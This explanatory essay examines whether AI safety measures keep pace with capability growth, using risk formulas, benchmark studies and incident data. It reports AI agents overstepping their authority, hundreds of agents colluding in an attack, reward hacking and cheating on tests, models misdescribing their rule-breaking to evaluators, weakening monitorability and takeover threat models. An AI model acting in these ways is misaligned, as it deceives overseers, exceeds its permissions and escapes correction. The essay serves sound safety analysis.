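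In 2026 heads of AI companies took up the argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes it as a call for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures can catch up. OpenAI has also said it can't assume safety work will keep up, according to the newsletter Turing Post. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that progress had already outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most capable systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

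The most prominent official version of this argument is a letter dated 29 November to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, from AISI's two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read its main conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* gives the wording. The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that without a change of course, AI systems could gain abilities faster than people learn to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

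The hedges matter and are easy to lose. The Associated Press report carried in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* changed "highly uncertain" to "not certain", which is much more confident. A lack of evidence that safety techniques will work is also different from evidence that they will fail. Someone approving a system should treat the lack of evidence as a reason to hold back, because in a safety case the burden of proof lies with whoever claims the system is safe. But the lack of evidence is a weak basis for forecasting what will happen.

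AISI itself gives reasons for doubt. According to Inc. Russia, these include shortages of computing power and training data, and the difficulty models have in interpreting ambiguous results, all of which could slow progress. Much of the evidence also comes from the developers' internal estimates. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, explains the main worry, which is that AI systems that help build better AI systems could bring dangerous abilities sooner and leave people less time to measure them and test safeguards. If the whole process ran without people, it would be recursive self-improvement. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports the letter's warning that signs of this might appear only after it had begun. That is a reason not to wait for clear proof, but it also makes the prediction hard to test beforehand.

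### Three meanings of "keeping pace"

People who agree that safety must keep pace can want quite different things.

Some take "keeping pace" to mean that safety should improve at the same rate as capability. That would hold risk steady only if harm grew in proportion to capability. Suppose the coding agent can soon handle tasks twice as long, and the company also gives it twice as many, so it does four times as much work. If its failure rate per hour halves, safety has improved by the same factor as task length, but the company will see twice as many failures. Capability and safety also have no common unit, so anyone can make the rates look equal or unequal by choosing the measures.

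Others use "keep pace" to mean that every system should meet the same limit on risk, however capable it is. Under this standard, a developer has to show that the expected harm from each new model stays within the limit, and if it can't, it has to wait or restrict how people use the model. Its safety methods don't have to improve at any particular rate.

A third group treats the arrival of each dangerous capability as a deadline. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a roadmap of the safeguards a company will need by each deadline. If a safeguard isn't ready, the company stops advancing, as with the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks.

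The premises support the fixed limit. If failures become more harmful and old methods may stop working, keeping risk from rising means checking each new system against the same limit. Safety and capabilities advancing at equal rates would achieve this only by coincidence. There is also a deadline if, beyond some level of capability, a failure would be irreversible or people could no longer correct the system. A safeguard developed after that point may be useless, whereas without such a level a late safeguard would still help, despite the harm caused by the delay.

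### The speed required

A simple model shows how demanding the fixed limit could be. Suppose an agent oversteps at a constant rate of λ times per hour of work, and a task takes L hours. The chance of at least one overstep in a task is

1 − e^(−λL) ≈ λL

where the approximation is close when the chance is small. If the agent does N tasks a year, the expected number of oversteps is

N × λ × L

If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. To keep the risk per task the same, λ has to halve every four months too, and so fall eightfold in a year. If the number of tasks also grows tenfold, keeping the yearly total the same requires λ to fall 80-fold, which means halving about every 58 days. The answer depends heavily on the doubling time:

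| Task length doubles every | Yearly fall in the hourly failure rate that holds risk per task steady | Yearly fall that holds total failures steady if the number of tasks grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 28-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 33-fold |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 53-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 80-fold |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 160-fold |

Suppose the coding agent's tasks take an hour each and it oversteps once in 10,000 tasks, exactly the company's limit. At 1,000 tasks a day, it oversteps about once every ten days. A year later it does 10,000 tasks a day, each eight hours long. If its hourly failure rate hasn't changed, it now oversteps eight times a day. To return to one overstep every ten days, it would have to overstep only once in 800,000 hours of work.

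The testing time grows by the same factor. By the rule of three, verifying the first limit takes about 30,000 clean one-hour tasks, which 100 copies of the agent could finish in less than two weeks. Verifying the later limit takes 300,000 clean eight-hour tasks, or 2.4 million hours of work, which would take the same 100 copies about 2.7 years. Even a developer that built an agent 80 times safer would have trouble proving it before the next model came out.

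Some of the improvement can come from the monitor. If the agent attempts a ninth as many unauthorised actions per hour, and the monitor misses a ninth as large a share of them, completed violations per hour fall 81-fold. As before, this works only if the agent and the monitor fail independently.

Tenfold growth in the number of tasks is an assumption, and real growth may be slower. The only related figures cover use inside OpenAI. Inc. Russia reports that each researcher there now oversees almost six eight-hour days of agent work per day, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. Total work per researcher, the product of N and L, has therefore risen about twelvefold, so λ would have had to fall by the same factor to keep failures per researcher steady. These figures exclude OpenAI's customers and the growth of its staff, but they suggest treating 80-fold as a demanding scenario rather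 than a forecast.

The most serious omission from the model is severity. If S is the average harm per failure, total expected harm is

N × λ × L × S

and a fourfold rise in S would turn the required 80-fold fall into a 320-fold one. Even this may be too kind, because an average hides rare disasters. Severity is also the part of the formula that the company can influence most directly. Good backups make a deleted database much less harmful without changing how often the agent deletes one.

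The model also treats every hour of a task as equally risky, but an agent may be more likely to overstep late in a long task, after it has met several obstacles. It also treats failures as separate events, whereas in July about 700 agents joined the same attack. Most forecasts of task length give the time a skilled person would need, so λ has to mean failures per hour of human-equivalent work. By this measure, an agent that finishes an eight-hour task in 20 minutes has done eight hours of work.

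### How fast capability is growing

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of task length, is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, of January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May the best models had reached horizons of 16 hours, and METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer ones. The measure therefore can't reliably show how fast the best models have improved since.

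AISI measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete without human help. In late 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a doubling time of about eight months for this length. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and the strongest models released since then are improving even faster. The four months used in the calculation is a reasonable middle value, but the plausible range is about three to eight months. The required yearly fall in the last column of the table would be 160-fold at three months and 28-fold at eight.

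Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. It estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before. Its September 2026 update gives about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress in the best models therefore seems to have sped up in 2024 and then continued at a fairly steady pace. Converting index points into doubling times requires an assumption about how the two are related.

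Evidence from inside Anthropic points to a more recent acceleration. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees and examining data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the 95 per cent interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to using AI in research, though it calls this estimate very uncertain too.

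According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses widen the range to between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in messier work.

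Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that removing the evidence made the work harder to check, but he agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

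If the doubling time for task length were halved, the yearly growth factor would be squared, so safety would have to improve much more than twice as fast to keep pace. A seven-month doubling time makes tasks 3.3 times longer in a year, while a 3.5-month doubling time makes them almost 11 times longer. Going from four months to two would raise the factor from 8 to 64. This is why even a modest, uncertain acceleration worries people who accept the argument that safety must keep pace.

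Mowshowitz (2026) drew a bolder conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. METR did report seeing no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment, and Infobae notes that METR had no confidence in this conclusion.

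### Learning safety by building capable systems

One objection is that safety research can't get ahead of capabilities, because researchers need capable systems to study. Nobody could observe how models behave when they recognise a test until some models could recognise tests. OpenAI's long-horizon model failed in ways that appeared only when the company's own staff began to use it. On this view, slowing capability also slows the safety research that depends on it.

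This is largely true, but it is an argument for access to capable systems, and researchers can study those in a laboratory for some time before anyone builds the next ones. Suppose a new generation arrives every three months and a research team needs six months to understand each one. After two years there will have been eight generations, and the team will have studied four. A slower schedule would let the team learn more from each. Learning from failure also requires failures that people can survive and correct. Most of the coding agent's oversteps were of this kind, but the failures of a much more powerful system may not be.

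### Barak and Christiano on alignment

Another objection is that models become better aligned as they become more capable, so safety partly takes care of itself. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 post on Windows on Theory. He calls the graphs "fake" because he drew them from intuition, without data.

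Barak thinks that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. He is especially encouraged that alignment has continued to improve even though people can no longer reliably supervise models at scale. He had seen no very significant scheming or collusion among models, so developers could use some models to monitor others.

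But he does not think the improvement is enough for the higher stakes that come with greater ability. Dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to attack all remain unsolved. He also disagrees that current models are aligned well enough to do the remaining alignment work for us. He expects this work to take many rounds of experiments, in which AI can help but won't be "a magic bullet". Meanwhile, he thinks companies will keep using AI for increasingly important things.

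This mixed picture has some independent support. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the British government's technology department, says the time the institute's red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Yet the red teamers found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

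The Hugging Face incident, four months after Barak's post, counts against his most hopeful point, because hundreds of agents worked together on the attack. It shows that agents can collude in practice. Models may still be able to monitor other models, since OpenAI's monitors did flag suspicious activity.

Paul Christiano sees that incident as much more ominous. He helped invent the training method based on human ratings, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, published by Christiano and Wiblin, he argues that training produces models that aim for high scores, and that some will cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the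 same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take full control.

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50 per cent if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real probability is much lower, but thinks it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He says any such figure is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to base it on, and he accepts that someone else might say 10 or 90 per cent.

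The evidence for the early part of his account is fairly good. Several developers have reported reward hacking, and models reason about how their work will be graded. The later part, from cheating on tests to seizing control, is a prediction, and the two missing elements he names are large. Still, even if his estimate were ten times too high, the chance of disaster would be about 5 per cent, which is more than enough to justify a great deal of safety research.

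Barak and Christiano disagree partly about what falling behind would be like. Barak mostly describes shortfalls that grow with the stakes and that better methods can reduce, so a fixed limit on risk suits his view. Christiano fears an irreversible outcome, which creates a deadline. He thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also called in an interview for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Barak doubts that a pause is feasible, or that governments would use the time well.

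### If progress is slower than it looks, or society adapts

The trends may exaggerate what AI systems can do in practice. A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for unsupervised work. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of METR's data by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the horizon for 80 per cent success is about a quarter as long as the horizon for 50 per cent. If the failure rate per hour is constant, an agent with a ten-hour horizon at 50 per cent could only take on tasks of about nine minutes to succeed 99 per cent of the time. Models may also have seen benchmark questions in training.

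These are good reasons to distrust a claim that AI can do a particular job, but they have much less effect on how fast safety must improve, which depends on the rate of growth. If the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter as long but also doubles every four months, it reaches any given length eight months later, and the required yearly improvement is unchanged. The extra eight months would help researchers but wouldn't solve the problem. A slower doubling time would help more, though if it were eight months instead of four, the failure rate would have to fall 28-fold a year rather than 80-fold, which is still very fast.

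Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society will have time to adapt, because organisations take years or decades to change how they work even when a technology is ready. This is probably right about hospitals and payroll departments. People have taken up chatbots quickly, and a survey cited by Margondai and colleagues found that 39.4 per cent of American adults were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. But asking a chatbot for a recipe is very different from letting it run a business.

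Slow adoption gives less protection against failures inside AI companies. These companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and some models, including the main one in the Hugging Face incident, are never released. Barak sees little sign that governments are using the available time to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks or economic disruption.

### When faster growth lowers total risk

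Economists have also questioned whether slower is safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, 2024) models an economy in which new technology can both create and reduce the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. It finds that faster growth often lowers the chance that such a catastrophe ever happens, for two reasons.

The first reason faster progress could reduce total risk is that the world spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until some protective technology arrives. If the technology takes 20 years to arrive, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. If progress is twice as fast and it takes ten years, the total risk is under 10 per cent.

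The other concerns how much consumption people will give up for safety. They give up more as they become richer, because an extra purchase matters less to them and the future they stand to lose is worth more. Aschenbrenner and Trammell therefore expect risk to rise and then fall as technology improves, and they expect faster growth to bring the safer period sooner.

Their result depends on fairly good policy and on speed adding little risk of its own. They accept that acceleration can raise total risk when either condition fails. In the example, suppose going twice as fast leaves too little time to test each new system and raises the annual risk from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. The total risk over ten years is then about 26 per cent, higher than on the slow path. The two paths are about equally dangerous if the annual risk doubles to 2 per cent.

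The argument for keeping pace can therefore still hold under the model, depending on whether danger comes mostly from the time spent with a given technology or from the rush to the next one. Most concerns about AI, such as untested models and safeguards that no longer work, are about the rush. But for a danger that already exists, such as criminals using current models to attack old software, reaching better defences sooner may well reduce the total harm.

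The benefits of growth may justify some risk. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones found that the acceptable level of risk depends greatly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value fast, even spectacular growth justifies only a small chance of extinction.

### The case for stopping instead

Some people accept all the premises but think "keeping pace" is the wrong goal, because safety research can't keep up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI development on its default course is unacceptably likely to lead to human extinction. It argues that governance research should focus on giving humanity the ability to restrict dangerous development, up to a complete halt at the frontier, once there is the political will. The LabourList opinion piece *AI superintelligence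 regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) calls for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people, for the foreseeable future. It points out that developers don't yet know how to control such systems, and that OpenAI itself has said nobody should deploy them without being able to control them.

Under a fixed limit on risk, a developer already has to stop whenever it can't meet the limit. The dispute is therefore about whether the evidence justifies stopping now, and who should have to prove what. Someone who expects harm to rise gradually can reasonably continue with frequent checks, but someone who thinks the first serious failure could be impossible to recover from has good reason to stop well before the limit, since the checks may be wrong.

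Barak's doubt that a halt is feasible is a serious objection, because if one company or country stopped, others that take less care could take the lead. But feasibility can change, and the institute's proposal is partly an attempt to change it by building the means to monitor and enforce a halt in advance. Safety research would still be needed during a halt, because existing models would remain in use and anyone who wanted to lift the halt would first have to show that the next systems could be safe.

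## How to measure whether safety is keeping pace

The most direct test would be to calculate whether expected harm rises with each new generation of models. The company using the coding agent could do this by recording how many tasks the agent does, how long they are, how often it oversteps and how much harm each overstep does. Developers keep most such records private, so researchers studying the whole industry rely on substitutes, any of which can improve while the risk rises. These include the amount of safety work, scores on safety tests, the strength of safeguards and experts' grades for companies.

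### Papers, staff, money and computing power

Research effort is the easiest thing to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety accounted for about 2 per cent of research articles on AI from 2017 to 2022, even though the yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled. The share can stay small despite such growth because the rest of the field grows too. It also depends on how safety research is defined. A broad definition includes work on helping image classifiers cope with blurred pictures, which has little bearing on whether an agent will try to get round a monitor.

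Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance and other non-technical safety work. He had put the total at about 400 in 2022, so his figures imply growth of roughly 40 per cent a year. He added up estimates for organisations he identified as working on AI safety, so his total probably leaves out many university researchers and many engineers for whom safety is only part of the job.

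Public figures on safety funding are incomplete. In February 2026 AISI announced that its Alignment Project was funding 60 research projects and that its total funding had reached £27 million, an average of at most £450,000 per project. *AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025) puts the cost of a single training run for a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. This comparison leaves out AI companies' own spending on safety research, which may well be much larger than the government's.

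Computing power might be the most revealing measure, because a company that gives it to safety researchers can't also use it to train or sell products. But companies rarely publish how they divide it, and their promises aren't a reliable guide. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received it and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

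A company can also raise the share of its research that counts as safety by relabelling work that serves both safety and capabilities, such as training on people's ratings. Staff counts will probably become even less informative as AI agents do more of the research. Low effort is still a useful warning sign, but high effort is very weak evidence that safety is keeping pace.

### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

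Test scores at least measure results. The difficulty is that a more capable model tends to score better on many tests, including some that developers present as tests of safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worked out a way to check for this:

1. Run a set of models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. Rescale each test so that the average score is 0 and the variance is 1.
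2. Find the weighted combination of these tests on which the models differ most, which statisticians call the first principal component. A model's score on this combination is its capability score.
3. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score means a safer model.
4. Calculate how closely the ranking by capability matches the ranking by safety.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. With m models and no ties, it is

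ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [m × (m² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80 per cent. The safety test has told us little about these models that we couldn't have guessed from their ability.

Ren and colleagues give an example of a high correlation: 81.5 per cent, between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college-entrance exams. The ability tests in their study had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. They call anything below 40 per cent low.

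Two popular measures of how well a model's answers match people's preferences did badly on this check. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that another model marks, had a correlation of 78.7 per cent with capability. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a correlation of 62.1 per cent. The correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same, at 79.8 and 61.5 per cent. A developer could therefore raise either score just by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress in alignment, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

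The sample included only 26 chat models, so a measured correlation of 62 per cent is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. The actual range is wider because several of the models came from the same families. The result for MT-Bench is firmer. All the models are now old, so the method matters more than the particular figures.

A property that correlates highly with general ability can still matter. If a more capable coding agent misreads fewer instructions, the company using it is safer in that respect. But the improvement would probably have arrived without any safety research, so it can't show that such research is catching up. A low correlation proves even less. It shows only that a benchmark measures something other than general ability, which would also be true if its scores were random, so someone still has to establish that it measures safety.

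### When tests with the same name disagree

It is hard to measure whether safety is keeping pace. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped benchmarks described as measuring much the same thing under labels such as "refusal" and "bias", ranked the models on each benchmark, and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure refusal, a model near the top of one should be near the top of the other.

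Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly. In some cases, tests agreed more because they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than because they shared a subject. The accuracy score on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, ranked the models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only measure of bias that companies report with a new commercial model.

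They also compared answers to individual questions, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assumes that the chance of a model getting a question right depends on the difference between the model's level of some hidden trait, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them, first using one trait score (θ) per model for both benchmarks, then using a separate score for each benchmark. If separate scores predict the hidden answers clearly better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things. The method assumes that each benchmark measures a single trait, but some don't, so a poor result is a reason to look more closely at a benchmark, not proof that it is bad.

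The tests may also agree weakly because "refusal" covers several different behaviors, and a model can reasonably have one without another. Whatever the reason, a buyer can't treat a good score on one refusal test as a measure of refusal in general. The study covered only single exchanges, so it provides no evidence about tests of agents.

Suppose the coding agent's developer announces that a new version scores 82 on a safety test, up from 70. If earlier models gained 5 points for each unit of capability, and the new one is 2 units more capable, then the capability gain would account for 10 of the 12 points. The other 2 may be progress in safety. The evidence for that would be stronger if the score on a second test with the same label also rose by more than expected, and if the developer had not trained the model on similar questions.

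Resistance to attack seems to be one property that doesn't automatically improve as models become more capable. Using results from the public competition of 2025, AISI found that differences in capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models withstood attacks. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 31 per cent, which is below the threshold Ren and colleagues set, though AISI calculated it differently. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

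### How long safeguards hold out

Because strong safeguards take deliberate work, the effort needed to defeat them is a better measure of progress than most test scores. The best-known figure is a 40-fold rise in that effort between two leading models released six months apart. An AISI expert needed 10 minutes to beat the earlier model using a publicly known weakness, while the later model took over 7 hours and required a new attack. But both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend most heavily, and the two attacks worked about equally well once found.

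A 40-fold rise between two models isn't enough to establish a trend. If the figure had kept rising 40-fold every six months from 7 hours in 2025, experts would have needed more than 11,000 hours a year later. The actual record is mixed. In December 2025 Gleave reported that his organisation, FAR.AI, had found universal jailbreaks for both Claude 4.5 Opus and OpenAI's o3 within a week or two of testing. Anthropic's newest filters later withstood a bug bounty. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human work have been a poor measure since then. A better measure would be the total cost of a successful attack, including wages and computing.

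OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. The test covered the model without its surrounding filters, so the full system may do better. But OpenAI chose the attempts itself, and a fixed set can't measure how long a determined attacker would need to succeed.

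Progress also varies by model and subject. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, and that a model could be much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to protect because users can easily remove the training to refuse and switch off any filter. The average improvement across all models would be much smaller than the 40-fold figure.

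Safeguards against biological misuse have improved, but the capabilities they restrict have also become more dangerous. Gleave cites a trial by Anthropic in which non-experts using Claude 4.5 Opus got almost twice as far through a protocol relevant to biological weapons as people who had only the internet. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had made no statistically significant difference.

Open-weight models eventually match the abilities of the best commercial models, so even perfect safeguards on commercial models would only delay misuse. The length of that delay is another measure of whether safety is keeping pace. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched commercial models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Defenders now have less time to patch their systems before open-weight models catch up.

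### Counting incidents

Incidents are the harm, or near harm, that everything else is meant to prevent, so their number seems an obvious measure. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses an open database of reported incidents, gives 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. That doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use. The number of reports is roughly

uses × incidents per use × share noticed × share reported

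and all four can change at once. Suppose there are 100 incidents one year and people report a tenth of them. The next year there are only 80, but journalists have become interested and people report a quarter. The count doubles from 10 to 20 while the true number falls by a fifth. A law that requires reporting has the same effect.

The bias can favour careless organisations, because those that search hardest for incidents have the most to report. AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine tests, and it published a report and a later investigation. A tester that didn't check its records might have had nothing to disclose. Counts also treat unequal events as equal, and they depend on what is counted. The Hugging Face attack could be one incident or 700, depending on whether one counts attacks or agents.

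Repeating the same test on successive models avoids most of these problems. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often AISI found models breaking the rules of cybersecurity tests unprompted. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), and its successors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 11.4 and 12.6 per cent. With samples of about 475 runs, each rate is uncertain by around 3 percentage points, so the three are hard to tell apart. The rates are also probably too low, because the automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

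A flat rate of misconduct isn't good enough if newer models also do more and longer tasks with more power to do harm. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted a more serious kind of misconduct, unauthorised supply-chain attacks, more often than earlier OpenAI models. In these attacks, an intruder tampers with software that others rely on. According to The Next Web, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters for the test, so the figures measure the model's tendencies and not the risk to customers.

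Response time is also a useful measure. In the Hugging Face incident, about seven weeks passed between the first sign of trouble, in late May, and OpenAI's decision to begin stopping the tests. If several companies published that interval for each serious incident, outsiders could see whether oversight was getting faster, which a longer list of incidents would not show.

### Whether monitors still work

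Most counts of misconduct depend on someone or something noticing it. Monitorability is how easily a system's harmful conduct can be noticed from its actions and written reasoning. In May 2026 AISI published a report on how monitorability might decline, then tracked the properties it depends on while testing new models before release. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

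Monitors may fall behind partly because they often read the model's reasoning, and a more capable model may be able to do a hard task while writing down less of that reasoning. AISI had raised this possibility a year earlier, when it tested ways to detect deliberate underperformance. In small models, detectors that examined internal activity worked well regardless of task difficulty, while monitors that read only the text became less accurate on harder tasks. Both became less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task. Models also make more honest mistakes on difficult tasks, which monitors can misclassify as deliberate.

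Evaluators can't rely on a model's own account of its behavior. The Decoder reports that when AISI questioned models about the rule-breaking in its cyber tests, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half the cases.

A weaker monitor can also make a system look safer. Suppose the coding agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and attempts one unauthorised action a day. A monitor that catches nine in ten attempts raises about 27 real alarms a month, and the agent completes about three violations. If a new version of the agent is harder to read and the monitor catches only eight in ten, there will be about 24 real alarms and six violations. The company will see fewer alarms, which looks like a small improvement, although the number of violations has doubled. It can detect the change by regularly planting attempts of its own and measuring how many the monitor catches.

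AISI's finding deserves more weight than a forecast because it comes from tests of actual models over several months. But it is one institute's result, and the weakening of the underlying properties doesn't show how much more misconduct monitors now miss in practice. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) refers to "several" properties, which is slightly more cautious than the paper's "many". AISI also acknowledges in its technical primer on the subject that people still have a poor understanding of how well many monitoring techniques work and where they fail.

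### A test that took five months to build

Model testers also have to keep pace, and in late 2026 they were struggling to. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of the computer network at a company doing secret commercial research. It was meant to be the institute's hardest test of hacking ability. In earlier simulated networks, called ranges, the designers had planted a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy had no planted route, and the model was told only to take control of the research systems.

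Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would pass the test. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the first time AISI used it, and then in all 12 attempts. At 95 per cent confidence, 12 successes in 12 attempts rule out a true success rate below about 78 per cent.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the results for three models:

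| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved every run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The result exaggerates the danger to a real company in some ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no defenders, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One important Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A set-up mistake also let the models reach protected systems more directly than the designers intended. Even so, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI calls its estimate of the models' abilities conservative, "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a larger budget could have improved their performance. A model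 can be more capable than its score suggests and still have more trouble with a defended network than with this one.

The important number for judging pace is how long a test stays useful once it is built. Zero Energy went from impossible to routine between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so its pass rate can no longer rank the strongest models. Time and cost still distinguish them, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time and money that GPT-6 Astra did. Test designers could keep a test useful for longer by reporting time and cost from the start.

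Other tests had already run into the same problem. By May, the best models were solving almost all of the longest tasks in AISI's older cyber suite, even with a limit on how much text they could process. Without the limit, AISI could no longer have calculated a reliable time horizon, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent in two of its categories, up from 94 and 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A score of 100 per cent doesn't show how much harder the tasks could have been before the model failed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also states that the model's observed abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with its success at Zero Energy, evidently because testers don't agree on what "hardened" means.

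Testers also lack time and computing power. In July, some told Axios that they now got days with a new model before its release instead of the weeks they once had, and that several groups often had to share one capped connection. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes one evaluation company that was asked for a harder test based on unpublished software flaws. Information about a single flaw could cost the company $50,000 to $100,000, with foreign governments bidding against it.

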